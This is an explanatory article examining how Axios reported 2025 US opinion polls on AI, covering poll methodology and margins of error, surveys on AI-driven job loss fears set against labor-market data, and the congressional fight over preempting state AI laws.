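# Axios reporting on AI opinion polls in 2025: jobs, preemption and partisanship

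## Axios, its AI polls and how to read them

Axios is an American news website, launched in 2017, that covers politics, business and technology in short bulleted items. In 2025 it reported on several surveys of what Americans think of artificial intelligence, one of which it co-sponsored. Congress was then fighting over a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1. The coverage kept returning to the fear of losing jobs to AI, federal preemption (federal law that overrides state law, or bars states from making it), and the division between Republicans and Democrats. An Axios item usually runs to a few hundred words and is seldom long enough to include the text of a question, so readers who want to know what a percentage measured have to go to the pollster.

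### Where the polls came from

Axios has run the Axios Harris Poll 100 with the market research firm The Harris Poll since 2019. The poll mainly ranks companies by reputation. According to Axios (2025), Harris asked 6,231 Americans early in the year to name the companies with the best and worst reputations, then had 16,585 people rate firms from the 100 most visible. In a last round, it asked "contextual" questions about brands and politics online, surveying 2,123 adults on May 8–10 and 2,117 on May 14–16. The 2025 finding on AI comes from that last round, not from the company rankings. Axios (2026) later reported a partisan split over AI firms from the rankings themselves.

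Other results came from sponsored polls, which a group with a stake in the answer pays for and often gives to one outlet first as an "exclusive". Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025) reported a survey by Fathom, a nonprofit that designs AI governance models for state legislatures. Axios told readers about that work, including Fathom's proposal to have independent organizations verify AI systems, which had ended up in a California bill. A month later, Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026) carried a poll "shared first with Axios" by the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group. The polling firm Morning Consult conducted the interviews on December 17–19, 2025.

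Axios also writes reports and columns around surveys that other organizations have released publicly. For example, Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) combines a Gallup figure on young people's hopes, an Economist/YouGov figure on the pace of AI, and data on canceled data centers. Although no sponsor picked these numbers for Axios, the reporter still chose which ones to present together.

### Who, when, for whom and in what words

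The Tech Oversight poll is good for practice because Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) gives every question with its answers. The poll surveyed 1,800 registered voters, though Axios wrote "most Americans" in its headline. Registered voters are older on average than the adult population that Harris samples, and some surveys about jobs cover only workers. Dates also matter, since Axios published the Fathom survey in December but the interviews took place in August and September.

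The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. According to the document, respondents read about a White House dinner that Trump gave for technology leaders, then about his executive order restricting state AI laws, and were then asked whether tech companies have too much influence in Washington. Sixty-one percent said yes. Perhaps as many would have said so without reading about the dinner, but this poll can't show that.

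Axios changed the meaning of two poll answers when it reported them. It said 45% think AI will make the economy worse. Morning Consult had asked whether AI will "improve the economy", and 45% disagreed, a group that includes anyone who expects no change. Axios also reported that 49% said Trump was pursuing a pro-Big Tech agenda, but respondents had been asked who benefits most when the president makes AI policies. The sponsor caused neither error, and sponsorship does not make a figure false, but it does mean that an interested party chose the questions and could decide whether to release the answers.

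Axios printed a margin of error of ±2 points for this poll, as Morning Consult did. The margin of error is the range within which sampling chance alone is likely to move a result. In a simple random sample of *n* people, a share *p* has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95% of such samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest, at 0.25, when opinion splits evenly, so pollsters take that as the worst case:

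1.96 × √(0.25/1,800) ≈ 0.023

The margin of error comes to 2.3 points, which Morning Consult evidently rounded down. The same calculation for Fathom's 2,036 interviews gives 2.17 points, the figure Axios printed in December.

Reporting the margin to two decimals overstates its precision, however, because the formula gives every respondent equal weight, while pollsters count some answers more heavily than others to make the sample resemble the population. The Economist/YouGov (2026) allow for this. The simple formula would give their survey of 1,549 adult citizens on May 9–11, 2026 a margin of ±2.5 points, but they report ±3.5, "adjusted for weighting". Their weights averaged one with a standard deviation of 0.989, and the usual correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + 0.989²), or about 1.41.

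The margin-of-error formula assumes a random sample, so it is harder to apply to panels of volunteers. Narrative Strategies (2026) acknowledged in reporting its own online poll that a traditional margin "does not strictly apply" to a non-probability sample. Harris instead reports a Bayesian credible interval, a range based on a statistical model, which it put at ±2.5 points for each May wave. None of these figures accounts for the effects of a question's wording or its place in the questionnaire.

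### The 77 percent who wanted AI slow and right

On May 27, 2025, Axios' *Americans to business* reported that 77% of Americans would rather companies build AI slowly and without errors, even if breakthroughs came later. The other 23% wanted companies to develop it quickly, even if they made mistakes. Majorities of every generation preferred the slower approach: 91% of baby boomers, 77% of Generation X, 63% of millennials and 74% of Generation Z.

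Axios did not print the question. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) quotes the winning answer as "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time" and gives the sample as 2,123 adults, which matches the May 8–10 wave. The two shares add up to exactly 100%, so respondents apparently could not answer "neither" or "not sure". Pollsters call a question with two opposed statements and no middle answer a forced choice.

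Forced-choice questions are useful because almost everyone will agree that AI ought to be safe when they don't have to give anything up. Here people had to choose between care and speed, and most American adults leaned toward care. The 54-point lead is far too large to be due to sampling chance.

But the options pair going slowly with getting it right and going fast with making mistakes, so someone who thinks slow companies also make mistakes has no option that fits. The only drawback listed for the cautious option is delayed breakthroughs. The question is also about what companies should do, not what the law should require, so the 77% cannot count as support for regulation, let alone for state or federal regulation in particular. It also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. AURN's headline went further than the data, since Harris asked how companies should proceed, not whether AI is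 advancing too quickly.

The generational figures also need care because Axios gave no subgroup sizes. If Harris reached about 400 people in each of two generations, the margin of error on the difference between them would be roughly 7 points. The 11-point gap between millennials and Generation Z would exceed that, but the 3-point gap between Generation X and Generation Z would not.

To explain these answers, Axios suggested under the label "our thought bubble" that the public may have learned from smartphones and social media that early mistakes made for business reasons are almost impossible to correct once a platform is established. The Harris Poll's newsletter, *The latest trends in society and culture*, attributed the same number to fear of white-collar unemployment and described Generation Z as the most exposed in entry-level jobs. Neither account cites a survey question about motives.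 Other answers in the newsletter would fit a more mundane explanation, that many people see no hurry. 71% said companies often overestimate their interest in AI-infused products, and 47% did not find it essential for companies to build AI into what they sell, up five points in a year.

The Harris question left out foreign competition, but Fox News (2025) included it. In December, Fox asked 1,001 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file, to choose between rapid advancement to keep a global lead over China and careful development to address risks at home. They preferred careful development by 80% to 19%. This different sample, reached mostly by telephone, leaned the same way even when the question mentioned China. Together, the two polls are better evidence than the Harris question alone. Future of Life Institute (2025) also asked about regulation and found that nearly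 three-quarters of adults favored slow, heavily regulated development, but the institute is an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI and campaigns for such regulation.

### What people would pay for caution

Fathom addressed the problem more directly in its next survey, which Forbes Tate Partners ran online from January 29 to February 4, 2026. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*, people rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, then saw the principles again with a trade-off attached, and finally had to choose between competing positions. Axios reports a sample of 2,036, the same number that Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) gives for the previous survey, which may be a coincidence or an error.

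Support remained high at the second step, when the questions named a drawback. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 86% still thought trust and verification important "even if it slows innovation", and 87% thought the same of accountability despite liability risks for companies. This supports the Harris finding and is stronger evidence, because respondents could reject the principle without endorsing mistakes. However, the drawbacks named would mostly affect companies.

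Respondents were divided over American control. When no trade-off was mentioned, 83% favored slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, until its risks are better understood. When asked to choose between international coordination on AGI and full US control of its own path, they split 49% to 41%. Axios reported that support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% once it required the United States to cede control. A Fox News poll from May 2026 showed the same pattern. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 80% favored protecting the public over promoting innovation, but only 51% favored coordinating with other countries and 49% favored acting alone.

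A second weakness relates more closely to the Harris question. The executive summary of Fathom's *AI Governance* describes the public as split on child safety between verification before launch and faster deployment with continued monitoring. Child safety was the most popular principle in the survey, and 90% called it very important. If people are divided over whether even child safety checks must come before release, the 77% figure makes "get it right the first time" sound like a stronger demand than it is.

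Fathom has an interest in the results because it promotes independent verification. *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails* presents them alongside state bills on independent verification. In line with that policy, the survey found that independent experts were the most trusted to set guardrails. Fathom says it takes no corporate money. It also published the splits that complicate its case, which counts in its favor.

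### Is AI moving too fast?

In 2026, several pollsters asked the question that AURN's headline had implied. Fox News (2026) asked registered voters about the use of AI in the United States, and RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the exact percentages. The nonpartisan Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked adults whether AI is advancing too quickly. YouGov asked twice in one month, and the second poll, by The Economist/YouGov (2026), let people answer "don't know".

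| Poll | Interviews, 2026 | Respondents | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Jan 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | 59% | 33% | 6% | not given |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Feb 17–23 | 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| The Economist/YouGov | May 9–11 | 1,549 adult citizens | 71% | 27% | 2% | no such answer |
| The Economist/YouGov | May 29–June 1 | 1,604 adult citizens | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |

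Between the two YouGov polls, the share answering "too fast" fell by six points, "about right" by five and "too slow" by one. These drops add up to the 12% who chose "don't know", an option only the second poll offered. The wording also changed slightly, but the added option is a likelier explanation than people changing their minds within three weeks. Axios used the higher "too fast" figure, from the first poll, in its "hate wave" story.

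All four majorities are below 77%, in large part because these polls offered a middle answer. Between 19% and 33% of respondents are content with the present pace, but Harris offered only slow or fast. Hardly anyone thinks AI is moving too slowly, so many of the 23% who chose speed in 2025 were probably comfortable with the existing pace rather than impatient for a faster one. The age pattern holds only in part. YouGov (2026) found that people aged 65 and over were the most likely to call the pace too fast, at 79%, in line with the boomers' 91%. But adults under 30 were the most likely to call it about right, so the poll does not show the more cautious Generation Z that Axios reported.

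Pew has the longest run of figures on the general mood about AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports six years of answers on how the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel.

| Feeling about AI in daily life | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
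| Both equally | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| Mostly excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, and the total has barely moved since. Yet Axios reported in a December 2025 headline that Americans were worrying "more than ever", based on a rise from 30% to 33% in Fathom's surveys. With about 2,000 people surveyed each year, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly three points, even before accounting for weighting. Gallup (2026) describes attitudes toward AI as improving for two years before cooling in 2026.

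Although Pew's total held steady, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 56% to 47% between 2024 and 2026.

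## What the surveys on AI and jobs measured

Young adults have also become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In June 2026, 73% of Americans under 30 told Pew that they expected AI to take away jobs over the next two decades, up from 61% in 2024, according to Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults*. That is a forecast about the country, but "fear of AI job loss" can mean at least four things: that people expect fewer jobs nationally, that they worry about such a loss whether or not they think it likely, that they think their own job or prospects are at risk, or that they believe they have already lost work to AI.

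In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a telephone poll of 1,562 adults on April 3–7, respondents were more likely to expect AI to reduce job opportunities nationally than to worry about their own jobs. Fifty-six percent thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, 13% thought it would increase them and 24% expected little difference. But only 21% of the 867 employed respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, and 56% were not concerned at all. Only employed respondents were asked about their own jobs, but that does not explain the gap, because 58% of white-collar and 64% of blue-collar workers also expected fewer opportunities.

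Someone can correctly expect AI to reduce job opportunities and also correctly expect to keep their own job. If AI removed one job in ten, nine workers in ten would keep theirs. Employers could also hire fewer people without laying anyone off. When Quinnipiac University asked again in March 2026, both figures had risen. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 70% of respondents expected fewer job opportunities and 30% of workers were concerned about their own jobs.

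### Axios's jobs coverage from May to December 2025

On May 28, 2025, a day after its story on the 77% who wanted AI built slowly, Axios published *Behind the Curtain*, an interview with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The article includes no survey or calculation to support either figure. It does mention Anthropic's research, which found that people were mainly using AI to help with their work rather than to do it for them.

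Axios also claimed that most Americans were unaware of the threat to their jobs and paid little attention. But Quinnipiac had reported six weeks earlier that most adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities. The claim fits better with how workers saw their own jobs, although calling them "unaware" assumes that Amodei was right about the threat.

On September 7, Axios' *AI job anxiety* reported that workers at all stages of their careers were increasingly anxious. It had no poll figures either. Axios spoke to a behavioral scientist, a product developer, a therapist and a psychiatrist. It also cited a weak labor market, in which employers added only 22,000 jobs in August, but acknowledged that AI's role in that market "remains a big unknown". The interviews help describe the anxiety, including the sense of powerlessness when others decide how to use AI, but they can't show how many workers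 feel it or whether that number is growing.

A poll released two weeks earlier found that 71% were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 4,446 adults on August 13–18, according to Quartz's *In the age of AI, most Americans fear for their jobs*. Quartz's headline describes fear for one's own job, but the 71% were concerned about job losses across the country and could easily include retired people with no job to lose.

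Axios next drew on Edelman's *Flash Poll* (2025), an online survey by the public relations firm Edelman in five countries, including 1,000 people in the United States, on October 17–27. Among Americans, 49% rejected the growing use of AI and 17% embraced it, figures that Fortune (2025) also reported. For the questions closest to job loss, Edelman showed people two statements and asked which was more likely to come true:

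- 54% of Americans thought people like them would be left behind rather than gain from generative AI. This was the view of 65% of those with low incomes and 47% of those with high incomes.
- 40% thought most people's careers and work lives would improve, which leaves about 60% who thought they would suffer.
- 70% thought business leaders would not be honest with employees about which jobs AI would eliminate, and how many. Both statements in this pair took it for granted that some jobs would go.

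None of these figures is the share of Americans who fear losing their job. Edelman asked people whether AI was making their own job less secure, but its results used the answers only to compare how different groups felt about AI. The "Red alert" edition of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* went further than the published figures when it cited Edelman for big majorities being "super-anxious that robots will eat their jobs".

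Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), which Axios covered on December 4, was more direct. It surveyed 2,040 people aged 18 to 29 on November 3–7. Fifty-nine percent saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, compared with 48% for outsourcing and 31% for immigration. Axios' *Gen Z loses faith in America* gave all three numbers but left out a related question about whether AI would create more opportunities "for you" or take more away. Forty-four percent expected to lose opportunities, 14% expected to gain them, 17% foresaw no change and 23% were unsure. Both questions measured the risk respondents saw to their own future prospects rather than to jobs they already held.

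### The lower-wage workers and the ±3.1 points

Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* was an exclusive on a poll by the research firm HarrisX for Merit America, a job-training nonprofit. From October 28 to November 11, HarrisX conducted online interviews with people who were working or looking for work, earned under $50,000 a year and had no degree above a bachelor's.

Axios reported a sample of 3,048 workers and a margin of error of ±3.1 points, but that margin fits a sample of 1,000. HarrisX's *Findings from a Nationwide Survey of Low-Wage Workers* (2025) gives 1,000 as the size of the national base sample. HarrisX then interviewed at least 200 workers in each of five states and five metropolitan areas so that it could report on those places separately, and weighted them down in the national result. The worst-case margin is 3.1 points for 1,000 people and 1.8 for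 3,048. HarrisX describes ±3.1 as the margin "at the national level" and gives margins of 5.8 to 6.8 points for the individual places.

The headline is also a little too strong. Merit America (2025) published the questions. HarrisX asked workers how likely they were to lose their job "in the future because of AI", and 49% said likely and 51% unlikely. Only when asked about having to change careers did a majority say likely, at 56%. Axios called this changing jobs, which is a smaller step. HarrisX also asked "How do you feel about AI?", and 52% felt negative. Axios reported this as 52% being "fearful or unclear" about how AI could affect their jobs.

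Seventy percent said they would stop AI companies from developing technology that could eliminate a lot of jobs. HarrisX notes that workers who thought their own jobs were safe also held this view, so it is better evidence of worry about other people's jobs than of personal fear. The sponsor's interest is clearest in the finding that 67% wanted the government to invest in job training when forced to choose between that and new social support for people who lose their jobs to AI.

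Axios's last jobs figure of the year came from the Morning Consult poll of 1,800 registered voters that Tech Oversight Project sponsored in December. Thirty-four percent strongly agreed and 35% somewhat agreed that AI will "eliminate or reduce job opportunities", while 19% disagreed and 11% had no opinion. Axios reported the combined 69% accurately. The figure is a loose measure of what voters expect nationally, because a voter who expects a slight dip in hiring gives the same answer as one who expects mass unemployment. Agree-or-disagree questions also tend to inflate agreement, since some people agree with almost any statement.

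### Why the figures range from 21% to 71%

The table groups the results by what they measured. It includes one poll from 2026 because none of the surveys that Axios reported in 2025 asked about jobs already lost.

| What the answer measured | Poll | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs nationally | Quinnipiac University, April 2025 | 1,562 adults | 56% |
| Fewer jobs nationally | Tech Oversight Project, December 2025 | 1,800 registered voters | 69% |
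| Worry about national job loss | Ipsos, August 2025 | 4,446 adults | 71% |
| "People like me" left behind | Edelman, October 2025 | 1,000 adults | 54% |
| Own job may become obsolete | Quinnipiac University, April 2025 | 867 employed adults | 21% |
| Likely to lose own job | Merit America, October–November 2025 | 1,000 low-wage workers, plus local samples | 49% |
| Threat to own job prospects | Harvard Institute of Politics, November 2025 | 2,040 people aged 18–29 | 59% |
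| Self or someone known has lost a job to AI | Axios, 2026 | People aged 18–34 | 27% |

Even the figures about people's own jobs range from 21% to 59%. Income explains little of the gap between Quinnipiac and HarrisX, because only 25% of Quinnipiac's workers with household incomes under $50,000 were concerned about their own jobs. Wording probably matters more. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned, while HarrisX asked whether they were likely to lose their job at any time in the future and offered no middle answer. HarrisX also included people looking for work, and it interviewed its respondents online half a year later. These polls therefore can't show that personal fear doubled between April and November. Quinnipiac's repeat of its own question is a better guide to the change, and it found that concern rose by nine points in almost a year.

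A Pew study published in April 2025, based on interviews in 2024, found that 64% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts. Axios reported that the public's figure had reached 71% by June 2026. The experts worked on or studied AI, so they knew the technology better than most people, but they were not necessarily authorities on labor markets and may have had professional reasons for optimism.

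### Feared and measured job loss

The 27% in the table comes from a poll by Axios and the research firm Generation Lab. It sounds like a measure of actual losses, but the words "or someone they know" make it hard to interpret. Suppose that a share *q* of workers have lost a job to AI and that each respondent knows *k* workers, chosen at random. The chance that a respondent knows at least one such person is

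1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If each respondent knows 100 people and about 0.3% of people have lost a job to AI, about 27% of respondents would know at least one of them. Real acquaintances are not a random sample, and respondents may be wrong about why someone lost a job, but a large percentage of respondents can know someone affected by a rare event.

*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, compares workers' fears with employment data more directly. The researchers asked workers for the probability that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20% overall, 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among those who did not. The six survey waves had about 25,000 respondents in all, but the researchers asked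 non-users this question only in the last wave, in March 2026.

The 20% is an average probability, while Quinnipiac's 21% is the share of workers who are worried. Fifty-three percent of non-users and 40% of users put their own risk below 5%, so a minority with high estimates pulled up the average. That fits with Quinnipiac's finding that most workers are not concerned.

To test whether the fears were coming true, Hartley and colleagues compared occupations that were more and less exposed to AI, before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Their model for an outcome *y*, such as job postings, in occupation *o* and month *t* is

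*y*(*o*,*t*) = *α*(*o*) + *δ*(*t*) + *β* × exposure(*o*) × after(*t*) + *ε*(*o*,*t*)

The term *α* accounts for lasting differences between occupations, *δ* accounts for changes that affect every occupation in a given month, such as a recession, and *ε* is the unexplained variation. The coefficient *β* measures whether the more exposed occupations fared worse after ChatGPT became available. When the researchers converted exposure into predicted AI use, a ten-point increase in use was associated with 2.7% fewer postings and a rise of 0.14 percentage points in the share of workers becoming unemployed each month. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero.

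This is good evidence against mass displacement up to 2025, but it doesn't rule out smaller effects. The confidence interval includes a rise of up to 0.37 percentage points in the monthly rate of job loss, about a third of the normal rate of 1.1%. The postings data end in February 2025, before Amodei's interview, and the unemployment data end that November. The method would also miss any loss that hit every occupation equally. Using a different measure of exposure, which Anthropic built from how people use its AI, the researchers found a significant 11% fall in postings. They discount this result because companies already trying to cut costs may adopt AI faster. That objection is reasonable, but the finding on postings is still less secure than the one on layoffs.

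Later data are mostly consistent with this. In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often automate with the company's AI. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he did see weaker hiring of young workers in highly exposed roles. Amodei, his employer, had by then gone back and forth on job losses. In May he suggested that workers might become far more productive at whatever AI could not do, but in June he warned that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

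*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the newest figures, from December 2026: Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 job cuts blamed on AI, against 319,000 construction jobs building data centers. The cuts go back to May 2023, and only about 1,200 came in October 2026, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). Goldman sees the damage mainly in fields such as marketing, graphic design, customer service and tech, so the new construction jobs do little to help most of the people affected.

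Announced job cuts fell 41% overall, to 692,510, in the first eleven months of 2026 compared with the same period in 2025, although cuts in technology rose 16%, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. Goldman's economists wrote in their outlook for 2027 that an "AI-driven layoff wave" had yet to materialize, according to Cameron (2026) in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*. They expect AI to displace more workers after 2027.

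The count of 208,000 is about 0.13% of the roughly 160 million people with jobs in the United States, spread over more than three years. An average risk of 20% within two years would mean about 32 million lost jobs. The count relies on employers' explanations, and a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway or avoid mentioning AI at all, but such errors would have to be enormous to close that gap. Neither prediction has failed yet, because the workers' two years run until March 2028 and Amodei's five until May 2030. Layoff counts also leave out jobs that employers never create. The evidence so far therefore gives more support to people who expect fewer openings, especially for the young, than to people who expect to lose their current job.

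### Did Axios feed the fear?

Amodei wanted to change public opinion. "The first step is warn," he told Axios in May 2025. A year later, Axios wrote that alarming headlines and predictions of a job-loss "bloodbath" were "clearly influencing the bad vibes". Its own headline for the Amodei interview had been "A white-collar bloodbath", which the later article did not mention.

The timing is compatible with the Axios interview having affected workers' concern about their own jobs. According to Quinnipiac University, that concern was essentially the same in April 2025 as in May 2023, and rose nine points only after that. But most adults already expected fewer job opportunities before the interview, so Axios cannot have created that belief. Other things also changed between the two polls, including the share of adults who had used AI for research, which rose from 37% to 51%.

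Experience with AI is a serious rival explanation. Hartley and colleagues found that each extra ten hours of AI use a week was associated with a 3.2-point increase in the perceived risk of losing one's job, even among similar people in the same broad occupation. They suggest that workers learn what AI can do by watching it do their own tasks. But on-the-job experience can't explain why people who didn't use AI at work still put their risk at 18%. Their estimate could have come from the news, colleagues or using AI at home.

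Thirty-eight percent of Americans told Edelman they would be more enthusiastic about AI if they stopped seeing so many stories about "nightmare scenarios", the lowest share for any of 13 possible changes. This is weak evidence against the idea that media coverage shapes opinion, because people are poor judges of what influences them and the question was not about jobs.

An experiment could show whether such stories can raise fear. Researchers would randomly assign people to read the Amodei interview, an article about McCrory's findings or something unrelated, then ask them about the country's jobs and their own, immediately and several weeks later. To show that Axios had this effect in 2025, they would also need interviews with the same people from before and after May 28 and records of what each person had read. The hardest part would be separating Axios's effect from that of everyone else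 who carried the warning, including Amodei, who repeated it on the television program *60 Minutes* that November.

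## The fight over state AI laws and the polls about it

On May 22, 2025, six days before Axios published its interview with Amodei, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The argument over preemption has continued ever since, but people have used the word for proposals that work quite differently:

- A moratorium with no federal rules stops states from regulating AI and puts nothing in place of their laws. Under the House text, which appears in Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*, no state could "enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years.
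- A national standard replaces state laws with federal ones. One example is the bill in Rep. Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), which would set federal rules for the most advanced AI models and override state safeguards.
- A funding condition leaves state laws valid, but a state that enforces them loses federal money. Senate Republicans tried this in June 2025 with grants for broadband.

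Someone can want a national standard and still oppose a moratorium, so their vote or poll answer on one is poor evidence of their view on the other.

### One rulebook or no rules

Supporters of preemption want companies to follow one set of rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that different rules in different states were onerous for the industry, according to Axios (2025). Republican senator Bernie Moreno made a constitutional argument, calling it "extraordinarily important" for the federal government to set the rules of interstate commerce, as Jackson (2025) reports in *‘Big Beautiful’ Bill Blocking US State-Based AI Regulations Passes House*. Supporters also argue that conflicting laws hurt startups most, because large companies can more easily afford lawyers.

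The other main argument is competition with China. When Trump signed his executive order on state laws in December, he said a patchwork of rules could stifle the industry while it battles Chinese competitors, according to ClickOrlando's *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025). Supporters of the moratorium also argued that the federal government would eventually write comprehensive rules, making state laws unnecessary at best.

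To illustrate the patchwork, TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, cited the more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in state legislatures that year. But most bills never become law. By late May, according to Axios, 26 states had enacted just over 75 AI measures, on subjects including deepfakes, copyright and whistleblower protection. The argument about China depends on how much these laws slowed companies down, which TechNet did not estimate.

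Opponents said the moratorium offered no rules of its own. Jeff Jackson, North Carolina's Democratic attorney general, told Axios in June that he sympathized with the point about small companies. But he thought the real choice was between a patchwork of laws from 50 states and "the overwhelming likelihood of nothing". Jackson was in Congress when ChatGPT appeared, and he recalled House leaders saying they would block every AI bill, including narrow bipartisan ones.

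Others objected on grounds of states' rights. Republican senator Ron Johnson did not want a federal standard either, and Hendrix quotes him as saying, "Let the states experiment." So even a good federal law, which would answer Jackson's objection, would not answer his.

There is a strong argument for one rulebook, but it supports a national standard. A moratorium makes the rules uniform only by removing them, so its supporters also had to believe either that Congress would act later or that no rules were better than state rules. Congress's record gave them little reason to expect it to act.

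### From the House to the 99–1 vote

The House passed the moratorium as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, by 215 votes to 214. *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025) describes the vote as largely along party lines. The bill also covered taxes, immigration and much else, so the vote doesn't show how many members wanted to stop state AI laws. Five days later, a Republican staffer told Axios that the provision had a solid chance in the Senate because few senators had come out against it. Two Republican senators, Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, had already expressed reservations.

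The Senate's rules were the more immediate obstacle. A reconciliation bill can pass by a simple majority, but under the Byrd Rule it may contain only provisions about the budget. On June 5, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and his colleagues therefore replaced the outright ban with a funding condition. States that enforced AI regulations would lose federal broadband money, according to Mintz's *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz’s Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium* (2025). The parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, accepted this version on June 22, and Axios reported that it had cleared a major hurdle.

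The next day Axios reported that the bill now called the moratorium a "temporary pause", although it still lasted ten years. It also reported a dispute about how much money was at stake. The bill provided $500 million in new funds, but Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, said the text put the whole $42 billion broadband program at risk, and Democratic committee staff agreed. A state could fairly easily turn down a share of $500 million, but if Calidas was right, the condition would have worked for many states much like a ban.

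Meanwhile, opponents were collecting signatures. In a June exclusive, Axios reported more than 25,000 signatures on petitions organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation, Accountable Tech and Public Citizen. By June 23, it reported over 60,000 on a petition backed by Public Citizen and other groups. These counts show that the groups could mobilize people, but signers choose themselves, so nobody can estimate national opinion from the counts. The exclusive also mentioned "polling" on Americans' worries about weak regulation but didn't name a poll.

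On June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise. Axios reported that it shortened the pause to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, images and likenesses. *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the R Street Institute, welcomed it, but other groups objected that even these laws would be exempt only if states proved that they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

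Blackburn soon abandoned the deal. She told Axios that until Congress passed its own preemptive laws on children's safety and privacy, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". She objected to the timing, and her statement leaves room for federal law to override state law later.

Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. According to Axios, Cruz said he regretted the failure to reach an agreement and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted no, which means Cruz voted to remove his own provision.

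The 99 senators who voted to strike the moratorium did not all oppose preemption. They included Cruz, who wanted it, Blackburn, who wanted federal protections first, and Johnson, who wanted neither a ban nor a federal standard. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat and a sponsor of the amendment, said the vote would allow senators to work on "a new federal framework", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Some Republicans objected mainly to the threat to broadband grants.

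Nobody knows how the vote would have gone if Cruz had defended his provision. Axios had calculated that four Republicans could remove it if every Democrat agreed. The bill then passed 51–50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie, so losing one more Republican would have defeated it. That gave the bill's supporters a good reason to drop a disputed provision, whatever they thought of state AI laws.

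### The defense bill, the executive order and 2026

Republican leaders tried again in the fall to preempt state AI laws, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense bill. This proposal was also a moratorium in effect. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) described it as overriding most state AI laws "without any additional federal regulatory framework". Trump supported it, but it divided Republicans, and the final bill left it out. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defense bill was not the "best place" for preemption and promised to look for another.

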